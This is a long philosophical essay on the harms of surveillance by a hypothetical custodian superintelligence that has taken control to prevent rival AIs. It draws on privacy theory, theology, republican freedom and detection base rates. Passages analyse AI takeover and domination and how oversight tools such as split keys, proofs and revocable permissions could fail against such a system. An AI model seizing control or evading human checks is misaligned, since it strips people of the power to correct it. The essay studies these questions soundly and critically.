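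Benn starts from the premise that people are choosers, with their own projects and their own understanding of what they are doing. An observer can spoil a project by changing that understanding. Suppose two friends are discussing a divorce on a park bench and notice a stranger listening. They could carry on with the same words, but they would now be speaking in front of him. Jeffrey Reiman's *Driving to the Panopticon* (1995) quotes Benn's remark that an observer can make an act impossible, because the person doing it now sees it differently. Benn concludes that a stranger who keeps listening without good reason fails to respect the friends, even if he never repeats a word.

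If the stranger is hiding behind a hedge, the friends don't see their conversation any differently, so Benn makes a different objection. Benn argues that the hidden listener falsifies their situation, because they choose their words believing they are alone and the listener deliberately makes that belief false. In the same way, the meteorologist might write a letter that she would never have written had she known the monitor would read it too. Her days feel just as they would without the monitor, but the custodian has arranged for her to be wrong about what she is doing in them.

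The best objection is that a false belief needn't harm the person who holds it. Posner takes roughly this view in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, where he imagines a stranger in a remote country looking at secretly taken nude photographs of a woman and then destroying them. In his view this does her no practical harm, although learning of it might distress her. The disagreement is about what makes a life go well. If only experiences matter, the meteorologist has lost nothing. If it also matters whether she gets what she wants, and she wants no one but her friend to read the letter, the custodian has harmed her without her noticing. If she has never cared who reads her letters, Benn can still hold that the custodian wronged her, but what she has lost is harder to identify.

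The custodian could end the deception by announcing the monitor. It would then be like the stranger listening openly, and she could no longer feel alone with her friend when writing to her.

### An empty guard house

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, with its cells in a ring around a guard post. Light from windows in the outer wall would silhouette the prisoners, so one guard could see them all. In *Discipline and Punish*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a metaphor for modern social control. Prisoners who know they are always visible behave as if the guard were looking, even when the guard post is empty, and so enforce the rules on themselves.

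A rumour that the custodian reads everything, even a false one, could make people as careful as an announcement would. A custodian with a superhumanly precise monitor would still frighten harmless people unless it could convince them that the monitor was that precise. It would gain little from their fear, since it would catch people plotting harm anyway.

People who only suspect they are being observed also find it hard to challenge this in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected as "too speculative" a claim by people who thought the government was probably monitoring their communications. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the legal scholar Neil Richards criticises American courts for often dismissing such cases on the theory that surveillance alone does no harm.

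### Losing an inner life of one's own

Reiman wrote about a plan for computerised highways that would record where and when people drove. Each record seems harmless, since anyone may look at a car on a public road. But different people normally see a person's journeys at different times, and Reiman thinks this protects her privacy much as curtains do. Once a system combines the journeys with her purchases, phone calls and medical history, somebody can see her whole life from a single point. Reiman calls this the informational panopticon.

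He describes several losses. The most familiar is that other people can use what they learn about the meteorologist to control her, through blackmail, a refused promotion or social pressure. A custodian that acted only against rival AIs and told nobody what it knew would spare her most of this.

Constant observation also removes options, even when no penalty follows. When a system records every trip, a driver can no longer go anywhere without leaving a record. She loses that option whether or not she knows about the recording. In the custodian's world, the meteorologist can't write a letter that only her friend will ever read, though she may believe she is doing so. This is a reply to the claim that secret observation leaves her options unchanged.

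A defender of the monitor can answer that almost any change removes an option of this kind. Nobody can now walk beneath a sky free of satellites, and few people feel the loss. Losing an option harms a person only if they have reason to want it. People probably have reason to want private letters but may not have reason to want unrecorded trips to the supermarket, so the argument doesn't support Reiman's worry about every record equally.

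Reiman also regards privacy as a social ritual through which people show each other that each owns her body and thoughts. Armies and monasteries allow little privacy because their members belong to something larger, and prisons suspend self-ownership as punishment. The informational panopticon suspends it for people who have committed no crime. Reiman considers this an insult even if the observer does no harm with the information and the person never finds out.

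But an insult that works as a message needs a recipient. By Reiman's own account, people learn that they own themselves by knowing they can withdraw from view, and someone who wrongly believed she could withdraw would learn the same lesson. Secretly observing her is then more like insulting her behind her back, which may express contempt but doesn't change how she thinks of herself. Reiman writes that the symbolic message "insults rather than injures", although he expects the injury to follow once people grow up receiving it.

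Reiman's explanation of how this follows is the most ambitious part of his argument and, he admits, the most speculative. He argues that people who feel visible expect others to judge them, so they act in acceptable ways, and their thoughts and feelings gradually adapt to how they act. They get less practice at making sense of their own strange longings, and their ability to criticise convention stays undeveloped. Eventually no one has to oppress them, because they have no desire to live differently. Reiman illustrates this with the film *Demolition Man*, in which the heavily monitored citizens of the future talk like children.

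A film is poor evidence, and the inference from behaviour to feeling is doubtful. Many people under repressive governments have conformed in public while keeping their own opinions. Reiman could reply that they could still express those opinions privately, in a kitchen or to a trusted friend, and that a monitor of intentions would remove that privacy.

Reiman has in mind conformity to the conventional tastes of neighbours and employers, whereas a custodian guarding only against a rival AI would have no view on anyone's poetry or love affairs. People who understood this might become timid only about computing. But they would have to know what the monitor counted as evidence of danger, which would be hard if it could draw conclusions from nearly anything.

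Reiman answers the objection that people with strong characters don't need privacy by arguing that they needed it to become strong, since they had to practise forming their own judgments while they were still vulnerable to pressure. If he is right, the meteorologist, who grew up before the monitor, might cope with it better than her grandchildren.

### Ideas that aren't ready for an audience

Richards makes a narrower claim that doesn't require anyone's personality to change. He starts from the premise that people make up their minds by reading, thinking and talking to others, often about ideas they will later reject. If they know someone is observing them, they may avoid new, controversial or deviant ideas. Richards concludes that a free society needs what he calls intellectual privacy, which protects this early stage of thinking from the state. He also warns that surveillance gives the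 watcher power to blackmail and coerce, a harm that doesn't depend on anyone becoming timid.

Suppose the meteorologist wonders whether the custodian has any right to rule. She might want to read the best arguments for overthrowing it, try out an extreme version on a friend, and abandon it a week later. A crude monitor would flag her for this, so she would be sensible not to start. A superhumanly precise monitor would recognise that she was only exploring, and if she could be sure of that, she would have much less reason for caution. This is the best objection to applying Richards's argument to the custodian, and it shows that accuracy can reduce a harm of observation as well as the number of mistaken arrests.

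The monitor's precision doesn't much help someone who wants to think about the one idea the custodian forbids. People sometimes start by exploring a plan and end by adopting it, and the monitor would be checking for that change. Even if the monitor never made a mistake, they would have good reason to avoid the subject, because they might talk themselves into the plan.

Richards wants governments to give up all secret surveillance programmes, but a programme that stayed secret wouldn't make anyone timid. His case against secrecy has more to do with accountability, since people can't challenge a programme they don't know about. That is a serious complaint about government, but it doesn't identify a harm to the person whose mail the government reads.

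In their reply, *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, Danielle Citron and David Gray argue that intellectual privacy is too narrow and politically fraught to base policy on. They would rather limit technologies capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. This would protect the meteorologist's privacy when she bathes or shops as well as when she reads, so nobody would have to decide which parts of her life counted as intellectual.

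### Different people, different secrets

In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), James Rachels gives a simple example of why someone might want privacy. The chess champion Bobby Fischer would be at a disadvantage if his opponent could learn how he had analysed an adjourned game. Rachels also wanted a reason that covered people with no opponent and nothing embarrassing to hide. He starts from the premise that relationships differ partly in what people share. Santa Clara University's *Why We Care About Privacy* illustrates this with what people tell a friend but not an acquaintance, a spouse but not an employer, or a doctor but nobody else. Rachels concludes that people need control over personal information to have these different relationships. Without it, friends, colleagues and strangers would all know the same things about a person, and that person's relationships with them would become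 more alike.

Reiman's criticism of a similar theory by the philosopher Charles Fried applies here too. Reiman thinks intimacy depends much more on how much people care about each other than on how much they know about each other. A passenger may tell a stranger on an aeroplane about his failing marriage without becoming close to her, and two people can be deeply attached before they have shared many secrets.

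Rachels's argument also applies only partly to the custodian. If the monitor repeats nothing, the meteorologist can still tell her friend what she hides from her employer, so her relationships with both can remain as different as before. On Rachels's theory, it would still seem inappropriate for the custodian to know as much about her as a spouse does without being any kind of companion.

If one partner knows about the monitor, it can also affect the couple's relationship. Malloggi (2017) summarises Robert Gerstein's view that people in intimate relationships are participants, and that awareness of an observer who judges them can change this. A couple who keep imagining how they look from outside have begun to observe themselves. This harm requires them to at least suspect that someone is there, so a couple who never suspected the monitor would remain participants.

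### Exposure to something that doesn't judge

Thomas Nagel argues in *Concealment and Exposure* (2002) that naked exposure is disqualifying in itself, whether or not anyone disapproves. He begins with the contrast between people's unruly inner lives and the limited public space they share. Conventions of reticence keep most of what people think and feel out of that space, which protects each person's autonomy and lets people with conflicting values live together in peace. On this view, exposure to a monitor would be harmful even if the monitor never disapproved of anyone.

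However, reticence is often more about what people mention than what they know. Two colleagues may each know that the other applied for the same job, and work together happily as long as neither brings it up. A custodian that knew everything but never mentioned it could leave all such arrangements in place. The meteorologist could still be polite to a neighbour she disliked without the neighbour finding out.

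But she couldn't keep up that front with the custodian. If she knew this, she would live permanently exposed to one observer, which Nagel considers disqualifying. If she didn't, she would keep up the front without realizing that one observer saw through it, and the complaint would be much the same as Benn's.

### God as an observer of every intention

Philosophers of religion have long considered an observer who knows every intention. Douglas Lackey (1984), in *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy*, argues that the right to privacy comes from moral autonomy, which people have even against a divine being. God therefore either knows everything and violates that right without justification, or holds back out of respect for privacy and can't be the perfect and final judge of all things. A custodian would face a similar choice, since anything it declined to know about people might be the start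 of a rival AI.

In *God and Privacy* (1992), Margaret Falls-Corbitt and Michael McLain argue for a God who refrains from observing what people choose not to reveal. They hold that respecting someone's autonomy means letting her choices largely determine what happens to her, including her choice about whether to reveal herself. They add that God gave people free will so that they could develop good character and close relationships, both of which require privacy. In *Privacy and Control* (1997), Scott Davison sets out their reasons and disputes each of them.

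- Intimacy involves choosing to tell one's story, and nobody can reveal anything to a God who already knows it. Davison replies that parents often ask a child about something they already know the child did. The child can still choose to confess, and the confession still matters.
- People can't learn that they deserve trust if God observes their every thought. Davison answers that trust requires giving up control, and that it doesn't require ignorance. He could trust his five-year-old nephew not to eat the candy on the table even while knowing that the boy would eat it.
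- Independent moral thinking has to consider repugnant ideas, which comes more easily if God listens only when asked. Davison points out that people who believed God was present have nevertheless thought such things, and even come to believe them.
- People whose thoughts also belong to someone else may not feel fully responsible for them. Davison expects the reverse, that an observer would make them feel more responsible and perhaps too much so. His thoughts don't become another person's just because that person knows them.

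These replies show that intimacy, trust and independent thought are possible under an all-knowing observer. They are weaker against the claim that observation makes these things harder. Davison considers it irrelevant that thinking is easier unobserved, unless thinking while observed is extremely difficult. But a life can go worse because many valuable things have become somewhat harder.

In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2022) use God for the opposite purpose, to argue that there is no moral right to privacy. They observe that Christians consider God morally perfect and also believe that God knows everything about everyone. If people had a right to privacy, God would have violated it more thoroughly than anyone else could. In Persson and Savulescu's view, acquiring information is something that happens to a mind, like feeling an emotion,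 and people can have duties only about what they do. They may have a duty not to break into a house to get information or use it for blackmail, but not a duty to remain ignorant.

They apply this to somebody who comes across a naked person lying in the street. The first glance violates no right, but continuing to look may, because it is an action. They also imagine beings with X-ray vision who learn people's secrets just by looking at their houses, without interfering with anyone's body or property. A custodian would be more like the passer-by who keeps looking, because it would have to install sensors, open letters and run the monitor every day, and someone could object to any of these actions.

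Björn Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, replies that Persson and Savulescu's argument works only if God exists or could exist, which they haven't shown. Even then, a person can lose some privacy without anyone violating a right, as when someone accidentally overhears a secret. And if God could choose not to know, a perfectly good God would know private things only when there was a strong enough reason. God's knowledge could show at most that other considerations sometimes override the right to privacy. Lundgren's reply seems stronger than the original argument, because a right can exist even if a perfect being always has a good reason to override it.

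### Why many believers don't feel wronged

Some people object to such a God. In *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or that God Exist)*, a philosophical dialogue, a character named William compares divine observation to voyeurs peeking in at windows. Myron Penner, in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, considers whether someone could rationally prefer that God not exist if God's existence ruled out something that seemed to make her life meaningful, such as complete privacy. Penner develops this argument but rejects it. Even believers can be ambivalent. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers asked people to describe parts of themselves they tried to hide from God, though an all-knowing God would already know about them.

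Still, many believers feel no grievance, and one of several possible explanations concerns how God knows. In the dialogue *He sees you when you're sleeping* (Rauser, 2018), Randal argues that God doesn't spy on anyone, because God simply knows all truths from eternity. Justin replies that people's thoughts are still not theirs alone. His reply has some force in God's case, and Randal's defence doesn't apply to the custodian anyway, because it has to observe people to find out what they are doing.

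Another explanation is that God has a special standing. In the traditional theology that Davison describes, God created the world and keeps everyone in existence from moment to moment, so it is hard to see how God could fail to know them completely. David Elliott and Eldon Soifer argue in *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state* (2017) that God has both an excuse for this knowledge, because God can't avoid having it, and a justification, because God has good enough reasons for having it. The custodian has no comparable excuse, because it could switch the monitor off. It also did not create the people it observes; people created the technology it came from.

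Trust may explain more of what believers feel. An article in Christianity Today acknowledges that somebody is always watching, but describes the belief that this Someone deserves trust, even when human authorities don't, as a comfort. It adds that people feel violated if God is on the fringes of their lives, but that the same presence feels like salvation if God is at the centre. If that is right, believers accept being known because of who knows them, and their calm is no evidence that people would accept a different observer with the same information.

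Love adds something that trust alone doesn't. Believers often think God understands how their lives feel as well as what they have done. John Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, calls a being omnisubjective if it has a perfect first-person grasp of everyone's subjective states. Someone who grasped the meteorologist's grief in this way, and cared about it, might be a comfort to her. A monitor could predict everything her grief would lead her to do, yet neither share the feeling nor wish her well.

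### When the observer doesn't care

An indifferent custodian wouldn't love the people it watched, and they would lose most of their reasons to trust it. The meteorologist might still rely on it, as people rely on a lock, if it had no use for her secrets. But it couldn't trust her in return. Davison argues that trust requires giving up control over the outcome, as God does by letting people choose wrongly. The custodian keeps control over the choice that matters most to it, since it would stop her from building a rival AI.

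A monitor's indifference would also remove some of what is offensive about human observers. Reiman writes that a peeping Tom treats his victim with contempt. A monitor with no curiosity or desire needn't do so, which would make its attention less humiliating. But Reiman also objects that people who can't withdraw from view become "someone else's data", and that objection would still apply to a monitor that valued people only as evidence.

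Davison quotes the Christian writer C. S. Lewis on the same difference. Lewis held that God always knows people completely, which ordinarily puts them in the same category as earthworms, cabbages and nebulae. They can't change how much God knows, but when they become aware of being known and wholeheartedly consent to it, they present themselves to God as persons instead of things. Davison sees this as a kind of control that people keep even when God knows everything about them. The meteorologist could consent to the custodian's monitoring in the same way, and that might help her live with it. But the custodian would read her letters just as closely if she refused, and it would treat her refusal only as a clue to whether she was dangerous.

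## The case that the harm lies in unchecked power

The custodian acts the same way whether or not the meteorologist consents, and some philosophers in the republican tradition would say that is the harm. On their view, she is wronged by a power she can't refuse, and reading her letters matters mainly because it adds to that power. The tradition is named after the Roman republic and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit.

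The republican tradition's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a master who has a legal right to whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes, these slaves have a good deal of it. Republicans reject that conclusion and define freedom as the absence of domination.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's definition of domination to superintelligence. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can interfere as it pleases, without being forced to respect the interests of the people affected as they themselves see them.

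Someone can therefore dominate without interfering, or interfere without dominating. Pettit discusses Nora, the banker's wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and refuses her almost nothing, but the law lets him overrule her, so he dominates her without interfering. The reverse happens when someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and asks the friend to return it only with a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes but does not dominate, because the friend is following the drinker's own instructions.

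Pettit thinks laws can work like the friend with the key if citizens control the government that makes them. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*, he uses the American colonies as an example of what happens without that control. The British crown didn't always tax the colonists without their consent, but its power to do so was reason enough for them to revolt.

### A monitor that never steps in

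In *A republican account of the value of privacy* (2015), the legal scholar Andrew Roberts applies this idea to privacy. He considers three groups of people who have lost their privacy: those who then suffer interference, those who know about the loss but suffer no interference, and those who never find out and are never interfered with. The harm to the last group is the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks that harm must change a person's experiences or options. Roberts answers that whoever holds the information may gain power over these people, even if they don't know it.

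In 2009, British regulators found that construction companies had been sharing secret files on about 3,200 workers and using them to decide whom to hire. Suppose one bricklayer on this blacklist had already left the trade and never applied to those companies again. He lost no work because of the list and never heard of it. On Roberts's account, it still harmed him, because it gave the companies the power to shut him out whenever he came back.

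The meteorologist is in the bricklayer's position, except that the custodian could interfere in far more than her job. She runs her storm model because the custodian lets her. Its restraint may make her life pleasant without making her free, and a more precise monitor wouldn't change that. If two custodians could both stop her at will, she would be equally dominated by either, even if one stopped only one person in a billion and the other stopped half the population.

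The monitor's share of this harm is less clear. The blacklist gave companies a new power, but a custodian that controls the factories and the robots already has enormous power. Switching the monitor off wouldn't free anyone if the custodian could switch it on again. Still, the monitor extends what the custodian can do, because without it the custodian could confiscate every computer but couldn't intercept one particular letter or turn one friend against another. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how many choices the power covers, so a monitor that understood everyone's private life would make the domination worse.

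In *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, Hoye and Monaghan make the stronger claim that indiscriminate mass state surveillance is "ipso facto dominating", as quoted in John Danaher's summary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. They argue that citizens have to ingratiate themselves with the state by following rules that the law barely mentions. This argument depends on people suspecting that they are being watched, so unlike Roberts's, it doesn't cover a secret monitor.

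Hoye and Monaghan also think modern surveillance involves so many overlapping agencies and companies that it works as though nobody were in charge. This is a problem for Pettit's view that only agents can dominate people, which is why the weather can limit what people do without dominating them. Danaher doubts the objection succeeds, since Pettit accepts that a group can be an agent. A single custodian AI avoids the problem because it decides what to do, so it is an agent. The problem would return if thousands of AI systems ran the world with no common plan.

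### Whether an unlikely interference matters

Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the republican definition. As Moen summarises their view, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it. Someone else's power to stop her doesn't by itself make her unfree. Carter and Kramer hold that this power reduces her freedom to the extent that the other person is likely to use it.

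If there is a 1% chance each year that the custodian takes the meteorologist's computers, her chance of running the storm model undisturbed for 40 years is about 67%. If the yearly chance is one in a million, that figure rises to 99.996%, and burglary is a greater threat to her work than the custodian is.

This view can still explain much of what is wrong with having a kind master. A slave may be able to insult the master or go to market, but if the master punishes insults, the slave can't insult him and then go to market. Carter and Kramer count such combinations as well as single acts, so even a gentle master removes a great many of them. Carter argues that the two theories therefore lead to the same judgments in practice about how free people are.

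Pettit objects that if freedom depended on probability, slaves could free themselves by charming their masters, since this would make punishment less likely. Yet having to charm a master looks like part of what it means to be a slave. Gerald Gaus supports the opposite intuition with the case of a former Soviet general who secretly keeps control of a nuclear missile. The general makes everyone less safe, but it seems odd to say that he makes everyone less free. A republican can reply that a missile is useless for controlling whom people marry or what they read. That reply doesn't help the custodian, because a monitor and a force of robots would let it control both.

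Niko Kolodny doubts that the mere possibility of interference is the real complaint. In any society, enough neighbours acting together could overpower any one person, so if possibility were enough, nobody could ever be free. Thomas Simpson argues similarly that a people able to control its government would itself dominate each citizen, but Lovett and Pettit reject this charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. The objection is weaker as a defence of the custodian, which can act without anyone's agreement. Neighbours have to agree before they can overpower someone, and any of them can refuse to join in.

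Kolodny thinks people object to subordination, that is, to standing below someone else in a social hierarchy. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) replies that Kolodny's book partly misrepresents the republican idea. He maintains that a slave is unfree no matter how much the master permits.

### A custodian certain to leave ordinary people alone

Suppose everyone knows for certain that the custodian will never interfere with anyone who isn't building a rival AI. Carter and Kramer would say the meteorologist is unfree to build a rival, or to do anything that includes building one, but is otherwise as free as she was before the takeover. She can insult the custodian and then run her storm model, the sort of combination of actions that a slave loses. Pettit's point about flattery doesn't apply, since flattery would gain her nothing.

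On Pettit's account, the custodian still dominates the meteorologist. Sparrow considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people and concludes that it would still be their master, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Kolodny's theory applies less clearly. The meteorologist plainly ranks below the custodian, but Kolodny is concerned with hierarchies among people, and being outranked by a machine that nobody regards as a social superior may not harm her in the same way as being outranked by a person.

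This is the hardest case for republicans. If nothing could ever lead the custodian to interfere with her, it will never use its power over her, and it is difficult to say what she would gain if it lost that power. She might reasonably want to live as nobody's subordinate, but that is a wish about her standing, and a person who didn't share it would have little to complain about.

The argument depends mainly on that certainty, however, and people living under a custodian wouldn't have it. They would see the same fifty years of restraint from a custodian that meant to leave them alone forever and from one that meant to do so only until it had built more robots. A custodian's rules could also widen without any change in its attitude to people. A discovery might make home computers capable of training a rival, or the custodian might hand over to a successor with slightly different goals. The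 meteorologist could then lose her storm model even though neither she nor her work had changed. If such changes are likely enough, Carter and Kramer have reason to worry about the custodian too. They would want wider restrictions to be unlikely, and Pettit would want people to be able to block them.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. Luck imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy alien civilisations before they can become a threat. An AI could prevent this only if it had the power to overrule humanity. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't control, and removing it would make the children's lives worse. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler that interferes only for the right reasons.

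Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be such a ruler, and a custodian that acted only to protect its own power clearly wouldn't be. If it prevented an atrocity, it would do so only by chance, and people would have no way to hold it to the purpose of preventing atrocities.

### Keys, permissions and proofs

Pettit holds that power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest its use. Sparrow adds that a government must listen to its citizens' reasons and be unable to carry on if it fails to convince them. The citizens' ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it. Openness alone doesn't meet this standard. In *A Republican Critique of Transparency*, Hall criticises the idea that people should trust a regime because it explains how it watches them, even if they have no part in setting the rules.

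Structured transparency arranges information flows so that a monitor answers only an approved question. Some of its tools look like real checks, such as permission that overseers can withdraw, but overseers may be unable to enforce the withdrawal against a custodian AI. Suppose a citizens' council can end the monitor's access to private letters with a month's notice. If a government agency kept reading the letters after that, the council could go to court and technicians could refuse to run the system, whereas the council could only ask a custodian to stop.

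Dividing the keys among several people has a similar weakness. Suppose the monitor can open a file only if three key-holders agree, and each has a 1% chance of giving in to an improper demand. If they decide independently, all three will give in to about one such demand in a million. If a single power can threaten all of them, the chance that all three give in may be close to 1%, or far higher if the threat is effective. Strong encryption might still keep a custodian out of files that were already locked, but the custodian could put a new camera in the meteorologist's study and read her next letter as she wrote it.

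A monitor could also prove that it was following an approved rule by publishing a digital fingerprint of the rule and attaching to every verdict a mathematical proof that the verdict came from that rule. If the custodian changed the rule, everyone could see that the proofs no longer matched the fingerprint. Somebody would still need the authority to approve the rule and the power to act when the proofs failed. The proofs also wouldn't reveal a second, secret monitor.

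The need for staff has been another check on human surveillance. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI researcher's personal post on the blog Windows on Theory, notes that about 1% of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the full-time secret police. Any of those people might have leaked a file or quietly ignored an order. The post warns that AI agents could give a government a bureaucracy that never leaks or disobeys. Even a well-meaning agent asked to audit one taxpayer might be unable to tell that someone had chosen that taxpayer for political reasons.

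If no one could refuse, these tools would mostly provide information. That would have some value, because people who learned that the rule had changed could hide their papers or stop writing certain letters. But they could contest the change only if the custodian needed something from them, such as their work, or if other AIs could restrain the custodian. Bales suggests that a group of AI systems might build institutions that limit each member's power over humans, perhaps because some cared about human flourishing and others didn't. People would then have some protection, but it would depend on the AIs that cared.

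### A custodian that limits itself

A custodian that wanted people to be free could try to bind itself by redesigning its motives so that it could never want to interfere with harmless people. A promise wouldn't be enough, because the custodian could break it. Sparrow suggests that human freedom would require something like this redesign, but doubts that humans could impose it on a superintelligence and questions whether a system so limited would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that a decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but is still an agent.

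Locking in the custodian's motives could also make its mistakes permanent. Sparrow points out that a machine's locked-in idea of people's interests might differ from their own. A custodian unable to want to harm the meteorologist might still sincerely believe that computing was bad for her.

The custodian could go further and give up the means to interfere. It might put the monitor on separate hardware that it couldn't alter, give people the only keys, and dismantle any robots that could take the keys back. By Pettit's definition this would make people free in those choices, even if they had no say in the decision, because the custodian would no longer have the capacity to interfere. But it would free them only by ceasing to be their custodian in those parts of life. People would also find it hard to confirm that it had dismantled all the robots.

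A custodian that feared a rival AI would have a strong reason to keep all its powers, since it might need them if the danger changed. It could most safely give up the powers it didn't need. If controlling the chip factories was enough to prevent a rival, it could destroy the monitor and give up its power over everything else, including people's letters, friendships and other work. On the republican view, people under such a custodian might be freer, even though they had lost advanced computing, than people who could compute as they liked under a custodian that read everything and could stop anything.

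### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

A 2026 dispute shows how limits on surveillance can depend on who is able to refuse to loosen them. The AI company Anthropic's contracts let the US military use its model Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused two days later. In March, the department designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered the removal of its products.

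A limit that allows every lawful use differs from one that rules out spying on Americans, though asking for the first isn't the same as planning to spy. The law can change, and it can already allow a good deal. The Windows on Theory post notes that governments sometimes get around restrictions on surveillance by buying commercially available data.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department also feared that people could die if it depended on a model that refused to cooperate during active operations, and it had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A supporter of the department could add that the supplier shouldn't decide what the military may do, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier's executives.

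The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. It found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy on AI safety, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

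On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

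The Pentagon didn't want its operations to depend on a supplier's consent, and Anthropic didn't want its business to depend on the secretary's. Anthropic could refuse the new term, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from going elsewhere. OpenAI then signed a contract that, according to a post by one of its researchers, also rules out domestic mass surveillance, including through purchased data. OpenAI won't work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now either, and its leaders have promised to announce any change. The researcher concedes that the contract doesn't rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries, and thinks the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds.

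The Americans these limits protect weren't party to either contract, and the companies or the Pentagon could renegotiate the terms without asking them. But they can vote, sue the government, or press Congress to write the limits into law. People under a custodian would have only the contract to rely on, and the custodian would be the only party to it.

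## How precisely dangerous intentions can be detected

A custodian that meant to keep such a contract could still break it by restricting harmless people whom its monitor misclassified as dangerous. Dangerous people are so rare that even a tiny error rate would produce a great many of these mistakes.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction even if they were certain to be caught. Nobody knows how many people would try to build a rival AI, but a convenient starting base rate is one in a million, or 8,000 plotters among eight billion people.

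Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 99.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags all but eight of the 8,000 plotters, but it also flags about eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for each plotter.

| False alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| one in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| one in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| one in a million | 8,000 | 1 |
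| one in a billion | 8 | 0.001 |

The false alarm rate therefore has to fall a thousandfold before the monitor flags as many plotters as innocent people. Raising sensitivity to 100% would catch the last eight plotters but leave all eight million innocent people under suspicion, though the custodian might care more about catching those eight than about clearing the innocent.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. A plotter is 999 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 999, raising them from about one to a million to about one to a thousand. Reaching even odds would take evidence that is a million times as likely to be found for a plotter as for a harmless person.

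A detector can have an impressive accuracy figure and still fall far short of this standard. Suppose a detector of plotters were as accurate as the neural network in *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* that guessed sexual orientation from photos, which was right 80% of the time on an evenly split sample. If its false positive and false negative rates were equal, a flag would raise the odds that someone was a plotter only fourfold, from one in a million to about four in a million.

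### Checking everyone again tomorrow

People change their minds, so the monitor has to check them repeatedly. If it reassesses everyone daily with a false alarm rate of one in a million, it flags 8,000 innocent people a day and raises about 2.9 million false alarms a year. To keep the yearly total at 8,000, the daily rate would have to be about one in 365 million. At a daily rate of 0.1%, if errors occurred at random, about 31% of humanity would be falsely flagged at least once a year.

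The monitor's false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged than if the errors were random. A novelist who writes about uprisings, for example, might be flagged every week. The custodian might eventually learn that she was harmless, or it might restrict her for life.

Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch a plotter. If it had an independent 50% chance of detecting her each day, her chance of escaping detection for ten days would be about one in a thousand. But someone who hides a plan well one day will probably hide it well the next, so repeated checks would help less than this calculation suggests.

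A second test can help more. If everyone flagged by the first test took another with the same error rates, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from eight million to 8,000, and the monitor would miss about eight more plotters. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. A second program that rereads the same letter may misclassify the same joke. Searching the suspects' houses would provide separate evidence, but it would also interfere with eight million innocent people.

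The custodian could instead look for plotters in a smaller group. Suppose only 100,000 people have the skills and chips to build a rival AI, and ten of them intend to. With the original error rates, the monitor flags about 100 innocent people along with the ten, so a flagged person has a one-in-eleven chance of being a plotter. Bostrom notes that a dangerous new technology might at first require expertise and equipment found only in certain laboratories, in which case screening applicants to those laboratories could make a real difference. This advantage disappears once ordinary people can do the same work at home.

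### Acts, intentions and future intentions

These calculations treat dangerousness as a single property, but a monitor could be looking for any of three things. Recognition means identifying an act that is already under way, such as a training run for a rival AI. Inference means working out that someone intends to carry out such an act. Prediction means forecasting that someone who doesn't yet have that intention will form it later.

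A more intelligent monitor would be much better able to recognize a dangerous program, because the evidence is already in the machine and the monitor could work out from the code what the program does, whatever it's called. The remaining difficulty is getting access to the machine. In Bostrom's Panopticon, even encryption wouldn't stop the authorities from monitoring people, because cameras would show what they typed and what appeared on their screens.

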